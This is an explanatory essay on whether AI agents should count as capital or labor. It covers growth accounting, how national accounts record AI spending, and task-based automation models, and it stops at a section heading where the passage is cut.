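# Should AI agents be counted as capital or as labor?

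## What capital and labor mean, and why AI fits neither neatly

Economists traditionally sort the inputs to production into land, labor and capital, called the factors of production. Capital consists of produced assets that stay in use for more than a year, such as machines, buildings and software. Labor is work done by people, which statisticians measure in hours and often adjust for skill. Official productivity figures depend on the division between capital and labor, and so do most theories of why economies grow and who gets the proceeds.

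AI agents don't fit neatly into that division. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work with little human direction. In a survey of the economics of such systems, Hadfield and Koh (2025) stress that they can plan and execute complex tasks over long periods. Companies build and own agents, as they do other equipment, and run them on chips. But agents do work that people do for a wage, such as writing software or answering customers. Some economists therefore model AI agents as capital, some as extra labor and some as a new factor of production, while a few treat them as a separate economy that trades with people.

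Part of this disagreement is about labels, which only affect where AI is counted. The rest is about assumptions that change the forecast, such as how fast companies can produce AI and how well it replaces people. Telling the two apart requires a few standard economic concepts.

### The production function and growth accounting

A production function is a rule that gives the output an economy gets from its inputs. The version that Robert Solow introduced in 1957, and that US statisticians still use, is

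Y = A × F(K, L)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the state of technology. A common special case is Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6. Doubling both inputs then doubles output, a property called constant returns to scale. Adding to only one of them brings diminishing returns. Suppose the economy starts with one unit of capital, one unit of labor and one unit of output. A second unit of capital adds 0.32 to output, a third adds 0.23 and a fourth 0.19, because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it.

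A factor's share of total income is its quantity times its price, divided by the value of output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook explains why these shares are useful. If markets are competitive, firms pay each input the value of what its last unit adds. If returns to scale are also constant, the shares sum to one, and each share equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. In the special case above, the shares are the exponents, 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labor.

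Whether capital's and labor's shares of income change depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of using capital. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms raise their ratio of capital to labor by only about 5 percent, so labor's share rises. With an elasticity of 2, they raise it by about 20 percent, and labor's share falls. With an elasticity of exactly one, the shares do not change. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe the case below one as a "weak link" economy, in which whatever is scarce and hard to replace holds back everything else. In such an economy, adding capital lowers capital's share of income because its price falls faster than its use grows.

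The growth-accounting equation follows from the production function by asking how much of each year's growth the inputs explain:

output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labor share × labor growth) + TFP growth

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth left after subtracting the combined growth of capital and labor inputs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that output in US private business outside farming grew 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7 percent and labor input 1.1 percent. Hours worked supplied only 0.4 percentage points of the labor growth, and a more skilled mix of workers supplied most of the rest. Together the two inputs grew 1.7 percent, which implies a weight on capital of a little under 0.4. TFP grew 0.8 percent (subtracting the rounded figures gives 0.9).

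TFP is a residual, though people often read it as technological progress. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms among the sources of TFP growth. TFP also includes the contribution of any unmeasured input, which matters a good deal for AI.

### What has set labor apart

In *Principles of Economics* (first published in 1890), Alfred Marshall defined labor as "the economic work of man, whether with the hand or the head", and capital as stored-up provision for further production. Taken literally, his definition of labor excludes AI agents. But it was useful because of certain facts about people, so how to classify AI agents also depends on how far each of those facts applies to a machine that does head work.

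Marshall argued that if free people entered the workforce the way "a machine, a horse, or a slave" does, their pay would do little more than cover the cost of producing and maintaining them. When the rental price of a machine rises, manufacturers build more of them until the price falls back toward cost. Higher wages don't lead parents to have enough additional children to push wages down in the same way, so wages can stay far above the cost of raising a worker.

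Labor has been scarce only for the last two centuries or so, so scarcity is not part of what the word means. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, points out that before industrialization the population could grow to fill the land available. Land was the bottleneck, and labor was cheap. Labor became the scarce input only once technology and machinery began to grow faster than population, and living standards in advanced economies have since risen about twentyfold.

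By law, workers also own what they earn, while a machine's earnings go to its owner. The slave in Marshall's list clearly did labor, yet the slave's owner took the proceeds. So ownership determines who receives the income, but it is a poor guide to what the work contributes to output.

Labor also differs from capital in that workers are consumers. The economy is meant to serve people, and Marshall put them at the center of the problem of consumption as well as of production. In the conventional view, as Korinek (2018) describes it in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, humans absorb consumption spending and supply labor services, while machines absorb investment spending and supply capital services. On this view, a worker's dinner is one of the things the economy exists to provide, and a server's electricity is a cost of providing such things.

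### An AI agent against each test

An agent is a trained model, which is a large file of numbers, running on chips. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, stresses that models are unusual in being expensive to develop but very cheap to copy, and that the copies can work in many places at once without tiring. But copying the file does not by itself add a worker, because every running copy needs compute, the processing capacity of chips, and somebody has to build and power the chips. The supply of agents can therefore respond to price much as the supply of machines does, with delays while chip production and power generation expand.

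That response could be faster than any possible with human workers. According to Korinek, the compute used to train leading AI systems grew about fourfold a year over the fifteen years to 2024, or closer to tenfold after allowing for better algorithms. US hours worked, by comparison, grew 0.4 percent in 2025. The compute figures are for training the leading models, though, not the number of agents at work.

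According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, firms buy a capital asset in one period and use it over many, and the asset wears out or becomes obsolete. Chips and models clearly fit this description. The Bureau adds that the firm using an asset normally owns it, so there is no market price for a year's use and statisticians have to calculate one, roughly the asset's price times the sum of its depreciation rate and a normal rate of return. Agents are less typical of capital in this respect, because many firms never own the agents they use and instead pay a posted price for the amount of work they order, much as they would for a temporary worker.

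An AI agent receives no wage. The income from its work goes to the owners of the model and the chips, and the agent buys nothing for itself. Today's agents are therefore capital in terms of both ownership and consumption.

The case for calling AI agents labor rests on the kind of work they do. Zeytoon-Nejad observes that earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort and made human thinking more valuable, whereas AI increasingly replaces the thinking, and he calls it "synthetic labor". This is not a strong argument on its own, because looms did weavers' work and calculators did clerks' work, and nobody counted either as labor. The range of work an agent can do is newer. A loom only weaves, but a firm can switch an agent from invoices to software by changing its instructions, as it could with an employee.

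That difference of degree matters because, in practice, K stands for inputs that investment can multiply but that still need people beside them, while L stands for inputs that can take on almost any task but that investment cannot multiply. For two centuries those properties came in fixed pairs, so economists could use one letter for each pair. An AI agent combines L's ability to take on almost any task with K's ability to be multiplied by investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes it as labor-like in production and capital-like in accumulation and ownership, which seems about right.

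### Three meanings of "accounted for"

People who ask how economists should account for AI may be asking where statisticians record spending on it, how it should enter a model, or whose income and consumption count, and these questions can have different answers.

How AI is recorded in economic statistics depends mostly on accounting rules. The *System of National Accounts 2025* (2024), the international rulebook behind GDP, defines production as an activity that uses inputs of labor, capital, and goods and services. Spending on AI can count as capital, as when a firm buys servers, or as purchased services, as when it pays monthly for another company's agent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity Release Technical Notes* list computers, software, and research and development among the assets that make up capital input, so most of the components of an AI agent already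 fit there. Labor input covers the hours of employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers, sorted by age, education and gender and weighted by each group's share of the wage bill. It has no place for an agent, which has no age, schooling or wage.

A modeler has more freedom, and recent papers model AI in different ways. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives AI a capital stock separate from ordinary capital, with its own investment and depreciation rate. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) instead adds the quantity of AI, X, to the quantity of one type of labor, L, so its equation for final goods contains the sum L + X. Edhan and Hellman write output as a function of three inputs, with effective artificial labor as the third.

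The choice among these three classifications affects the economics less than other parts of the equations do. The plus sign in L + X means that a unit of AI perfectly replaces a unit of that labor, at any scale. Someone could rename X "capital" and every result would stand. In the same model, X does a worker's job but is produced like a machine, by a separate AI sector that employs its own workers. Wages and growth would be different if AI were an imperfect substitute for labor, or if producing X took different inputs.

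*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, compares a "Tool World", where AI only makes people more productive, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and researchers and multiply. The economy usually grows much faster in Agent World. Sytsma says this is to be expected, because the study assumes that human population growth limits the economy only in Tool World. The gap comes from removing that limit, and giving agents a different name would not produce it.

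Whose income and consumption count is partly a question about property and partly an ethical one. At present all the income from AI goes to people, though very unequally, so adding up human incomes misses nothing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a more distant case, in which production no longer needs human thinking and AI systems accumulate physical capital in parallel with people. Growth speeds up, but the AI takes a rising share of the economy and all of the extra growth. Total output, even if recorded correctly, would then be a bad measure of how people were doing. Korinek offers a form of accounting that could handle such a world, treating both humans and machines as entities that absorb output to maintain themselves or multiply, so that human absorption plus machine absorption equals total output. His equations can describe an economy that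 serves machines, but they don't settle whether the machines' absorption should count as a benefit.

The question can have three different but compatible answers for the same agent. Statisticians can classify it as software, a modeler can treat it as a perfect substitute for an accountant, and all the revenue it brings in can go to human shareholders.

### One economy, booked four ways

The way statisticians treat AI can greatly change the measured sources of growth, even when the economy itself is the same. In a hypothetical economy, output grows 6 percent in a year, ordinary capital 3 percent and human hours 0.5 percent. If statisticians do not measure AI, and give capital a share of 0.4 and labor 0.6, capital contributes 1.2 percentage points of growth and labor 0.3. The remaining 4.5 points count as TFP growth, an extraordinarily high rate.

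Suppose they now measure AI services separately and find that these grew 40 percent and earned 10 percent of all income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the cost shares of all measured inputs must sum to one, so AI's share has to come out of the others. If capital and labor each give up 5 percentage points, their shares fall to 0.35 and 0.55. (Some AI income could easily have been counted as labor income before, for instance in the earnings of a self-employed consultant whose agents do part of the job.) Capital then contributes 1.05 percentage points to growth, labor about 0.28 and AI 4, which leaves TFP growth of about 0.7 percent.

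The same AI services could also go into the capital column or the labor column:

| Treatment of AI | Capital: share, growth | Labor: share, growth | AI: share, growth | TFP growth | Output per unit of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 0.40, 3% | 0.60, 0.5% | none | 4.5% | +5.5% |
| Own factor | 0.35, 3% | 0.55, 0.5% | 0.10, 40% | 0.7% | +5.5% |
| Part of capital | 0.45, 11.2% | 0.55, 0.5% | in capital | 0.7% | +5.5% |
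| Part of labor | 0.35, 3% | 0.65, 6.6% | in labor | 0.7% | −0.6% |

TFP growth falls from 4.5 to 0.7 percent because statisticians measure AI. Once they have a quantity and an income share for it, TFP growth is the same whether they classify AI as capital, labor or a separate factor. How they split AI's 10 points of income between capital and labor hardly matters either. If the original books had put all of AI's income under capital, with shares of 0.45 and 0.55, TFP growth would have started at 4.4 percent instead of 4.5.

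The label does change whether measured labor productivity rises or falls. If AI counts as capital, labor productivity is output per human hour, which rises 5.5 percent. If AI counts as labor, weighted by its share of the combined income just as the Bureau weights different groups of workers, total labor input grows 6.6 percent and output per unit of it falls by about 0.6 percent. Each figure is correct under its own definition. Counting AI as labor also raises the labor share to 65 percent, although human workers still receive 55 percent.

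The least reliable number in the example is the 40 percent growth in AI services. It accounts for 4 of the 6 points of output growth, and it depends on how statisticians compare this year's AI services with last year's, which were worse and probably more expensive. If they estimated that AI services had grown only 20 percent, TFP growth would be 2.7 percent, four times as high, even if everyone agreed on whether to call AI capital or labor.

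People use these tables to make forecasts. Suppose a chip shortage will limit the growth of AI services to 10 percent next year, while the shares, the growth of the other inputs and TFP growth stay the same. An economist who has measured AI adds up the contributions and expects output to grow 3 percent. An economist who has left AI out and extends the 4.5 percent TFP trend expects 6 percent. The higher forecast is right only if AI services keep growing 40 percent a year, but its equations don't include that assumption.

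## AI as a capital asset in the national accounts

National accountants count AI as capital, specifically as a kind of software, partly because the accounts have no other category for it. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, trace AI spending through the accounts of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP. One of the BEA's methods calculates GDP by adding up incomes: employees' pay, taxes on production less subsidies, business profits and depreciation. An AI agent receives no pay, so the BEA has to count the income from its work as business profits or depreciation. To count it as labor income, the BEA would need to invent a wage that no employer pays and subtract the same amount from profits.

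A trained model also meets the usual criteria for a produced asset, as does payroll software, which statisticians have counted for decades.

### How AI became a line under software

The 2008 edition of the international rulebook did not mention AI. For the 2025 edition, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts compared seven official definitions of AI in a guidance note, *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*. The group concluded that AI fits best among intellectual property products, the asset class that also includes research and development, software, films and mineral exploration.

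The manual's definition of these products fit AI imperfectly. It described them as the result of research, development or innovation that leads to knowledge, which the developer can then sell or use. The working group readily accepted that AI results from development work. But an AI system performs tasks as well as containing knowledge, and the group conceded that the definition suited "something that is the result of intellect" better than something intellectual. An economist could have used that concession to argue that agents are labor. The group instead proposed widening the definition to include "the creation of artificial intelligence systems", which kept AI among the assets.

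The group also proposed a class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems", with AI as an "of which" item, a sub-line that shows how much of the total is AI. It kept the hardware out of this class for what it called pragmatic and analytical reasons.

The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, the consultation draft of the digitalisation chapter for the *System of National Accounts 2025*, keeps the class and the sub-line, but only encourages countries to report AI separately. It describes AI as "a special type of software" because software controls the system, even when the system includes data and hardware. Its passage on AI does not address the puzzle about intellect. The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted a resolution on the new edition in June 2025.

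Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, describe the outcome as a distinct asset for AI, whereas Highfill and her BEA colleagues write that they do not view AI itself as an asset type. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds because, according to the working group, the old software class already covered AI, so the new sub-line shows AI separately without adding to investment or GDP.

### Where each payment goes

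GDP depends on how a business pays for its AI. The national accounts count a payment as either investment or intermediate consumption, which covers the goods and services a business uses up in making its products. The classification depends on who owns the asset and who bears the risk, regardless of the work the asset does.

| What a business pays for | How national accountants book it |
|---|---|
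| An agent that its own staff build | Investment in software |
| A licence for more than a year, or a one-year licence that renews automatically | Investment in software |
| A monthly subscription or a fee per token | Intermediate consumption |
| A machine with AI inside, such as a self-driving tractor | Investment in equipment |
| Its own data center and chips | Investment in structures and equipment |
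| A long-term contract for a dedicated server, at the user's own operating risk | Investment, through a financial lease |
| Training data with more than a year of use in it | Investment in data, separate from the AI |
| A data feed that a running agent needs | Intermediate consumption |

(A token is a chunk of text, about three-quarters of a word on average, and AI companies charge many business customers by the token. A household's chatbot subscription is final consumption, so it enters GDP directly.)

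The distinction between the second and third rows matters most for agents. In one of the BEA's worked examples, a computer design company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and then sells a custom program for $100. The $25 is intermediate consumption, so the design company adds $75 of value, the AI company adds $25, and GDP rises by $100. If the same $25 had bought a three-year licence, it would count as investment, the design company's value added would be $100, and GDP would rise by $125 that year. The design company would appear a third more productive with the licence, even though the agent writes the same code.

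The extra $25 is partly real, because the company still holds a licence with nearly three years to run. But GDP doesn't subtract depreciation, so only a net measure would deduct the $25 as the licence ran down.

The national accounts treat building an agent the same as buying one outright. In the BEA's other examples, a telecommunications company either pays a developer $100 for a customer-service application or does $50 of research and $50 of programming itself. GDP rises by $100 either way. A competitor that pays another company per conversation to use its agent has no such asset, even if the two agents give customers identical answers.

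In-house agents are hard to value. When statisticians can't estimate a market price, they use the cost of production. An agent that cost $1 million to build and does $10 million worth of work therefore enters the accounts at about $1 million, and the rest shows up, if at all, in its owner's profits.

The 2025 rules treat data as a separate asset, so including training data in the AI's value would count it twice. The working group recommended leaving it out. If a company spends $6 million on a model and $4 million on data to train it, the accounts show $6 million of AI software and $4 million of data. A company that buys the same model from a vendor may well record $10 million of AI software, because the vendor's price has to cover the cost of the data, a discrepancy the working group acknowledged. The United Nations draft adds an exception that allows the AI's cost to include a database built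 solely for one AI program, if the database cannot be reused.

### Data centers in the US accounts

Chips and buildings are clearly capital. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus for training AI at about $8.2 billion, all of which counts as investment. Two-thirds of it is for computing equipment, and the rest is for real estate and power.

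*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that US investment in information-processing equipment and software grew at annualized rates of 36, 20 and 5 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Investment in computers and related equipment alone grew at rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent.

The effect on GDP was much smaller, because GDP excludes imports. An imported server that costs $100 adds $100 to investment, but the same $100 is subtracted as an import. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the buildout by itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. But the server adds the full $100 to the US capital stock, so growth accountants will credit it with a contribution to output for as long as it runs.

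Much of the buildout's direct contribution to GDP should come later, when data centers sell their services. Carpinelli and her coauthors calculate that, at current prices and utilization, those services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. This holds for sales to households and customers abroad, but sales to American businesses add to GDP only through what those businesses produce.

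Ownership is also becoming less clear. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that technology companies increasingly finance data centers through leases and joint ventures, which separate the user of the computing from the owner of the building. Under the draft rules, a leased data center goes on the tenant's books if the tenant bears the operating risk, and otherwise on the landlord's. So two companies that use identical data centers may report quite different amounts of capital.

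Carpinelli and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have bought much of their computing from cloud companies instead of owning large data centers. When a lab rents a chip to train a model, the rent is part of the cost of an asset and counts toward the lab's own investment, but when it uses the same chip to answer customers' questions, the rent is an operating expense.

### What official figures can show so far

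American official statistics have no separate AI industry because production of AI and AI services is spread across sectors (BEA 2026). The detailed tables behind GDP have separate entries for three types of powered woodworking saw blade but no product category for AI alone.

Highfill and her coauthors propose a satellite account, a supplementary set of tables that covers one theme from the regular accounts. Compilers would choose the relevant products (chips, software, computer and data services, research), estimate what share of each is AI, and add up the associated output and jobs. The satellite account would stay within ordinary GDP, whereas the AI GDP proposal would measure the output of AI computation separately from human GDP.

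The shares are difficult to estimate. The National Science Foundation's surveys have identified AI research separately since 2019, but chip statistics mostly lump AI chips in with others. The BEA's director promised experimental figures on the size of the American AI economy within the year (Arora 2026). On 29 September, an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch, and the BEA still listed the figures as planned after that date. Britain's Office for National Statistics is also compiling an AI account, and *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes its approach.

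Such an account would measure how much AI the country produces, but measuring how AI affects the businesses that use it requires a separate calculation. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a 2026 BEA working paper, estimates these effects indirectly. In its baseline model, AI is associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

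### AI as more software capital

Growth accountants who accept the capital view treat AI as faster growth in software and related assets. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, credit software and software research with half of the 2 percent annual growth in US labor productivity from 2017 to 2024 and half of the 1.2-point acceleration since 2012–2017. The abstract of a longer version, posted on Marginal Revolution's *AI is everywhere but in the productivity statistics…* (2025), puts AI's eventual contribution at up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

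Their conclusion that AI is already materially affecting official productivity figures seems too strong, because the calculation covers software of every kind and most of the period came before generative AI was in wide use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve find that AI has had small effects on aggregate productivity so far, and they attribute the recent pickup mostly to older causes.

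In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary paper on the measurement problem for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, the same four economists (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) define AI as a bundle of software, data and compute, all of which fit into existing asset categories. Their main complaint is about rented AI. The 2025 rules count some long-term cloud contracts as the user's assets, but most businesses get AI through subscriptions and pay-per-use access, which still count as intermediate consumption.

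They propose treating these fees as rent on a "shadow" stock of capital that the user works with but doesn't own:

AI fees = rental price of AI capital × quantity of AI capital in use

For example, suppose that the industries using AI pay $600 billion in wages, earn $20 billion from AI that they own and spend $40 billion on AI fees. In the official figures, AI capital earns about 3 cents for every dollar of wages in those industries. Adding the fees raises this to 10 cents. The same fees must then be subtracted from the AI companies' capital income, because they currently appear in those companies' profits, so the national total barely changes.

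In US data, the share of income going to software capital rises sharply from 2017, mostly within the software-producing industries. When Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments to the capital income of other industries, the gap between the two groups narrows appreciably. However, they could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing, so some of those payments are for web hosting and file storage.

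Some fees also pay for things that last. A business may rent computing power to train an existing model further on its own records, then use the result for years. The rules count that model as an own-account asset, but it will usually go unrecorded unless statisticians can separate the training costs from the company's other cloud spending. Retraining staff and redesigning work around agents can also have lasting benefits, but most of these costs fall outside the official definition of an asset.

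Bontadini and colleagues also argue that recording AI fees as intermediate consumption makes TFP growth look too low in AI-using industries while spending on AI is rising fast. This argument is less convincing. If an industry's fees rise by $10 million at constant prices, recording them as intermediate consumption reduces the growth of its value added by $10 million. Recording them as rent on capital avoids that reduction, but growth accountants then attribute $10 million of the growth to capital. TFP growth is the same in dollars either way, and nearly the same in percentage terms while fees are a small part of value added.

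### An asset that dates quickly and may improve with use

The harder problem in measuring AI at constant prices is working out how much AI a dollar buys from one year to the next. Bontadini and colleagues fitted a trend to 19 releases of leading models between March 2023 and March 2026. The price per token fell 24.5 percent a year. Adjusted for the models' growing capability, it fell 38.5 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 14 to 56 percent. Haskel (2026), one of the four researchers, gives a round figure of 30 percent in a summary on his own site.

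Even that wide interval understates the uncertainty. To adjust for quality, they divide each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmark tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so GPT-5 counts as about 15 percent more capable. But the index's zero point is arbitrary. If every score were 100 points lower, GPT-5 would count as 67 percent more capable, and quality-adjusted prices would fall much faster. They also left out DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that launched at 3 percent of GPT-4's original price, because they regarded it as a one-off competitive shock.

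The accounting rules determine which statistics an error in the price index affects. Suppose statisticians miss half of an agent's improvement. If businesses pay for the agent by the token, AI companies' real output and their customers' real inputs are understated by the same amount. The two errors cancel in GDP, but measured productivity is too low for AI companies and too high for their customers. If businesses hold multi-year licences instead, the error does not cancel, and real investment, GDP and the capital stock are all understated.

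Falling prices also make AI expensive to own. A model file doesn't wear out, but it loses value as equally good models get cheaper. Suppose a model cost $100 million, investors require a 5 percent return, and the price of an equivalent model falls 40 percent a year. Owning the model for a year then costs about $45 million. A statistician who assumed the model would lose only 10 percent of its value would put the cost at $15 million and give AI far too little weight among the sources of growth.

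The working group had nearly the opposite concern, because it expected AI that learns on the job to improve with age and outlast other software. Its example was Stitch Fix, a clothing service whose AI gets better at choosing clothes as customers keep some items and return others. The group wanted statisticians to record the improvement as a fall in the subscription's price if the company subscribes to the AI, and as a growing flow of services from the same asset if the company owns it. Both treatments are sensible in principle, but an owner makes no new purchase when its AI improves, so statisticians have no transaction from which to measure the improvement. An agent may also improve at its job and lose market value in the same year, if newer agents improve faster.

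### Borrowing software's past

Bontadini and colleagues estimate how easily businesses substitute one input for another, using data on nine industries in twelve countries for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. The estimated elasticity between total capital and labor is 0.54. When they split capital into three kinds, every elasticity falls between 0.38 and 0.89. All are below one, so an input that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of costs. In a simulation where the prices of computers, communications equipment and software fall 10 percent a year, the share of costs going to these inputs reaches zero within 30 years, and labor's share rises.

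The rising labor share is reassuring for workers, but the data end in 2019 and describe software that mostly needed a person to operate it. An economist who applies that software's elasticity to agents assumes that agents replace people to the same degree, and the rising labor share follows from that assumption. Bontadini and colleagues recognize that if AI takes over tasks that have needed human judgment, the elasticities could rise above one, and labor's share would fall.

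## AI as capital that performs tasks in growth models

Growth economists already use a task model in which machines can replace people, so they can treat AI as capital without assuming that it needs a person to work with it, as older software did. The model divides production into tasks and assigns each one to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Machines count as capital (K) whether they do a tenth of the tasks or nearly all of them.

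### Two centuries of automation

The case for counting AI as capital is mainly historical. Aghion and colleagues model AI as the latest stage of automation that has gone on for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny and the steam engine to electricity and computer chips. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, add the examples of the combine harvester, which replaces dozens of people who once threshed grain by hand, and software, which does most of what typists and travel agents used to do. Economists count all of these as capital. If AI belongs in the same series, they can check their models of it against two centuries of data on growth and incomes, whereas they would have almost no historical data on a wholly new factor of production.

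Jones and Tonetti also conclude from the history that automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $40 an hour to settle four claims an hour, or $10 a claim. It has no reason to use an AI agent that costs $14 a claim. Once the agent's price falls to $10, the insurer can switch, but it saves nothing at first. The savings come later, as the agent keeps getting cheaper while the clerk would have stayed at about $10 a claim.

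Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. In an earlier draft, from January, they calculated that private business would have had almost no TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950. These numbers are rough. The estimated gap fell from at least 5 points in the January draft to at least 3 in the March one, and the January draft relied on ChatGPT to estimate what fraction of tasks machines did in each period.

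### Zeira's simple version

Joseph Zeira published the simplest task model in 1998. In the form that Aghion and colleagues give it, machines do some tasks and workers do the rest, and each task takes a fixed share of total spending however cheap it becomes. Combining all the tasks gives

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

As in Solow's production function, Y is output, A is technology, K is capital and L is labor. The exponent α is both capital's share of income and the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. In an ordinary production function, α is a constant that economists estimate from income data, but here it rises whenever machines take over another task.

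Automation speeds up growth in this model because investment can add machines but can't add workers. If technology improves at a rate g and people invest a constant share of output, output per person grows in the long run at

g / (1 − α)

Better technology directly adds g to the growth rate of output per worker. Some of the extra output then goes into new machines, until machines per worker grow as fast as output per worker. This adds α times the growth rate, where α is the share of tasks machines do. Growth therefore equals g plus α times growth, which simplifies to g/(1 − α). With technology improving 1 percent a year, output per worker grows 1.5 percent a year if machines do a third of the tasks and 2 percent if they do half. It would grow 10 percent a year if they did nine-tenths.

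The model fits the twentieth century badly. Growth and capital's share of income should both have risen as machines took over more tasks, but in the United States both stayed fairly stable for most of the century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep α constant. Aghion and colleagues instead changed the assumption about how well one task can substitute for another.

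### Why the tasks people still do come to dominate costs

In Zeira's version, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Aghion and colleagues set it below one, so an abundance of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another. A hospital with unlimited scans, for example, still needs surgeons. Within any task that machines can do, though, machines and workers are perfect substitutes. A single elasticity between capital and labor would hide this difference between substitution within tasks and substitution across them.

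If machines do a fraction β of the tasks, output is

Y = A × [β^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number and the elasticity between tasks is 1/(1−ρ). With an elasticity of one half, ρ is −1. If A is also 1, the equation becomes much easier to read:

Y = 1 / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L]

The table uses this equation for an economy with one unit of labor.

| Machines (K) | Share of tasks machines do (β) | Output | Capital's share of income |
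|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 3.6 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 4.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 76% | 8.7 | 50% |

If machines can still do only the same half of the tasks, having ten times as many raises output by only about 80 percent, and having unlimited machines would just double it. With ten times as many, the tasks that machines do become so cheap that buyers spend little on them, and 91 percent of income goes to workers, who do the other half. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, with farming the usual example.

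In the last row of the table, machines also take on more tasks. Capital's share returns to 50 percent, and output is more than four times its starting level. Automation raises capital's share while the falling price of machine-made output lowers it, so the share can stay stable if the two effects happen to balance.

These opposing effects can balance for a very long time. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the same workers concentrate on ever fewer tasks, and the term (1−β)²/L shrinks by about 2 percent a year, as it would if the workforce were growing 2 percent a year. In the long run, output grows at that rate too. In a simulation of this kind by Aghion and colleagues, growth settles at 2 percent and capital's share of income levels off at about a third, leaving two-thirds for workers, even though machines end up doing nearly every task.

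This result holds only if automation is slow relative to investment. For example, suppose people invest 21 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and a dollar of machines in a fully automated economy would produce a dollar of output a year. In the simplified equation, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives 2 percent growth and a capital share of one-third. But if machines take over more than 8 percent of the remaining tasks a year, the capital share approaches 100 percent and growth approaches 16 percent. AI is counted as capital in both cases, so the different outcomes come only from the speed of automation.

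Aghion and colleagues also had to assume that automation was the only kind of technological progress. But machines also get better at tasks they already do, as when the tractor replaced the plow. If the model includes these improvements and capital's share still stays constant, growth speeds up instead of staying steady. Jones and Tonetti credit a 2024 paper by B. Jones and X. Liu with a more natural route to stability, in which better machines lower capital's share about as fast as automation raises it. So the task model can reproduce the steady growth and stable capital share of the twentieth century, but it doesn't imply that they will continue.

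### When machines do everything

If machines do all the tasks, labor drops out of the model and output is A × K, the level of technology times the capital stock. Machines help to build more machines without being held back by a shortage of workers, and growth accelerates for as long as A keeps improving. An economist can therefore count AI as capital and still predict rapid growth.

Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research, treating the discovery of new ideas as another set of tasks. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks each year and the elasticity is again one half, a constant number of scientists does the work of a research staff growing 2 percent a year. How fast technology then improves depends on whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If they make no difference, technology also improves 2 percent a year. If machines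 do all the research and discoveries make further ones easier, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time, so the equations presumably omit some physical limit. If good ideas are running out, AI might search faster than people do, but, as Aghion and colleagues note, it would not change what there is to find.

Even a superintelligent AI might leave some tasks hard to speed up. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will speed up only once machines do the vast majority of the tasks that hold output back.

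The history of computing is strong evidence that one abundant input can't transform an economy by itself. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because fast computers still did a narrow range of tasks, while agents increasingly make some of the decisions too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) similarly objects that general-purpose AI may not leave the long tail of unautomated tasks that earlier machines left. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), disagreement over such bottlenecks explains most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts.

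### One formula, two forecasts

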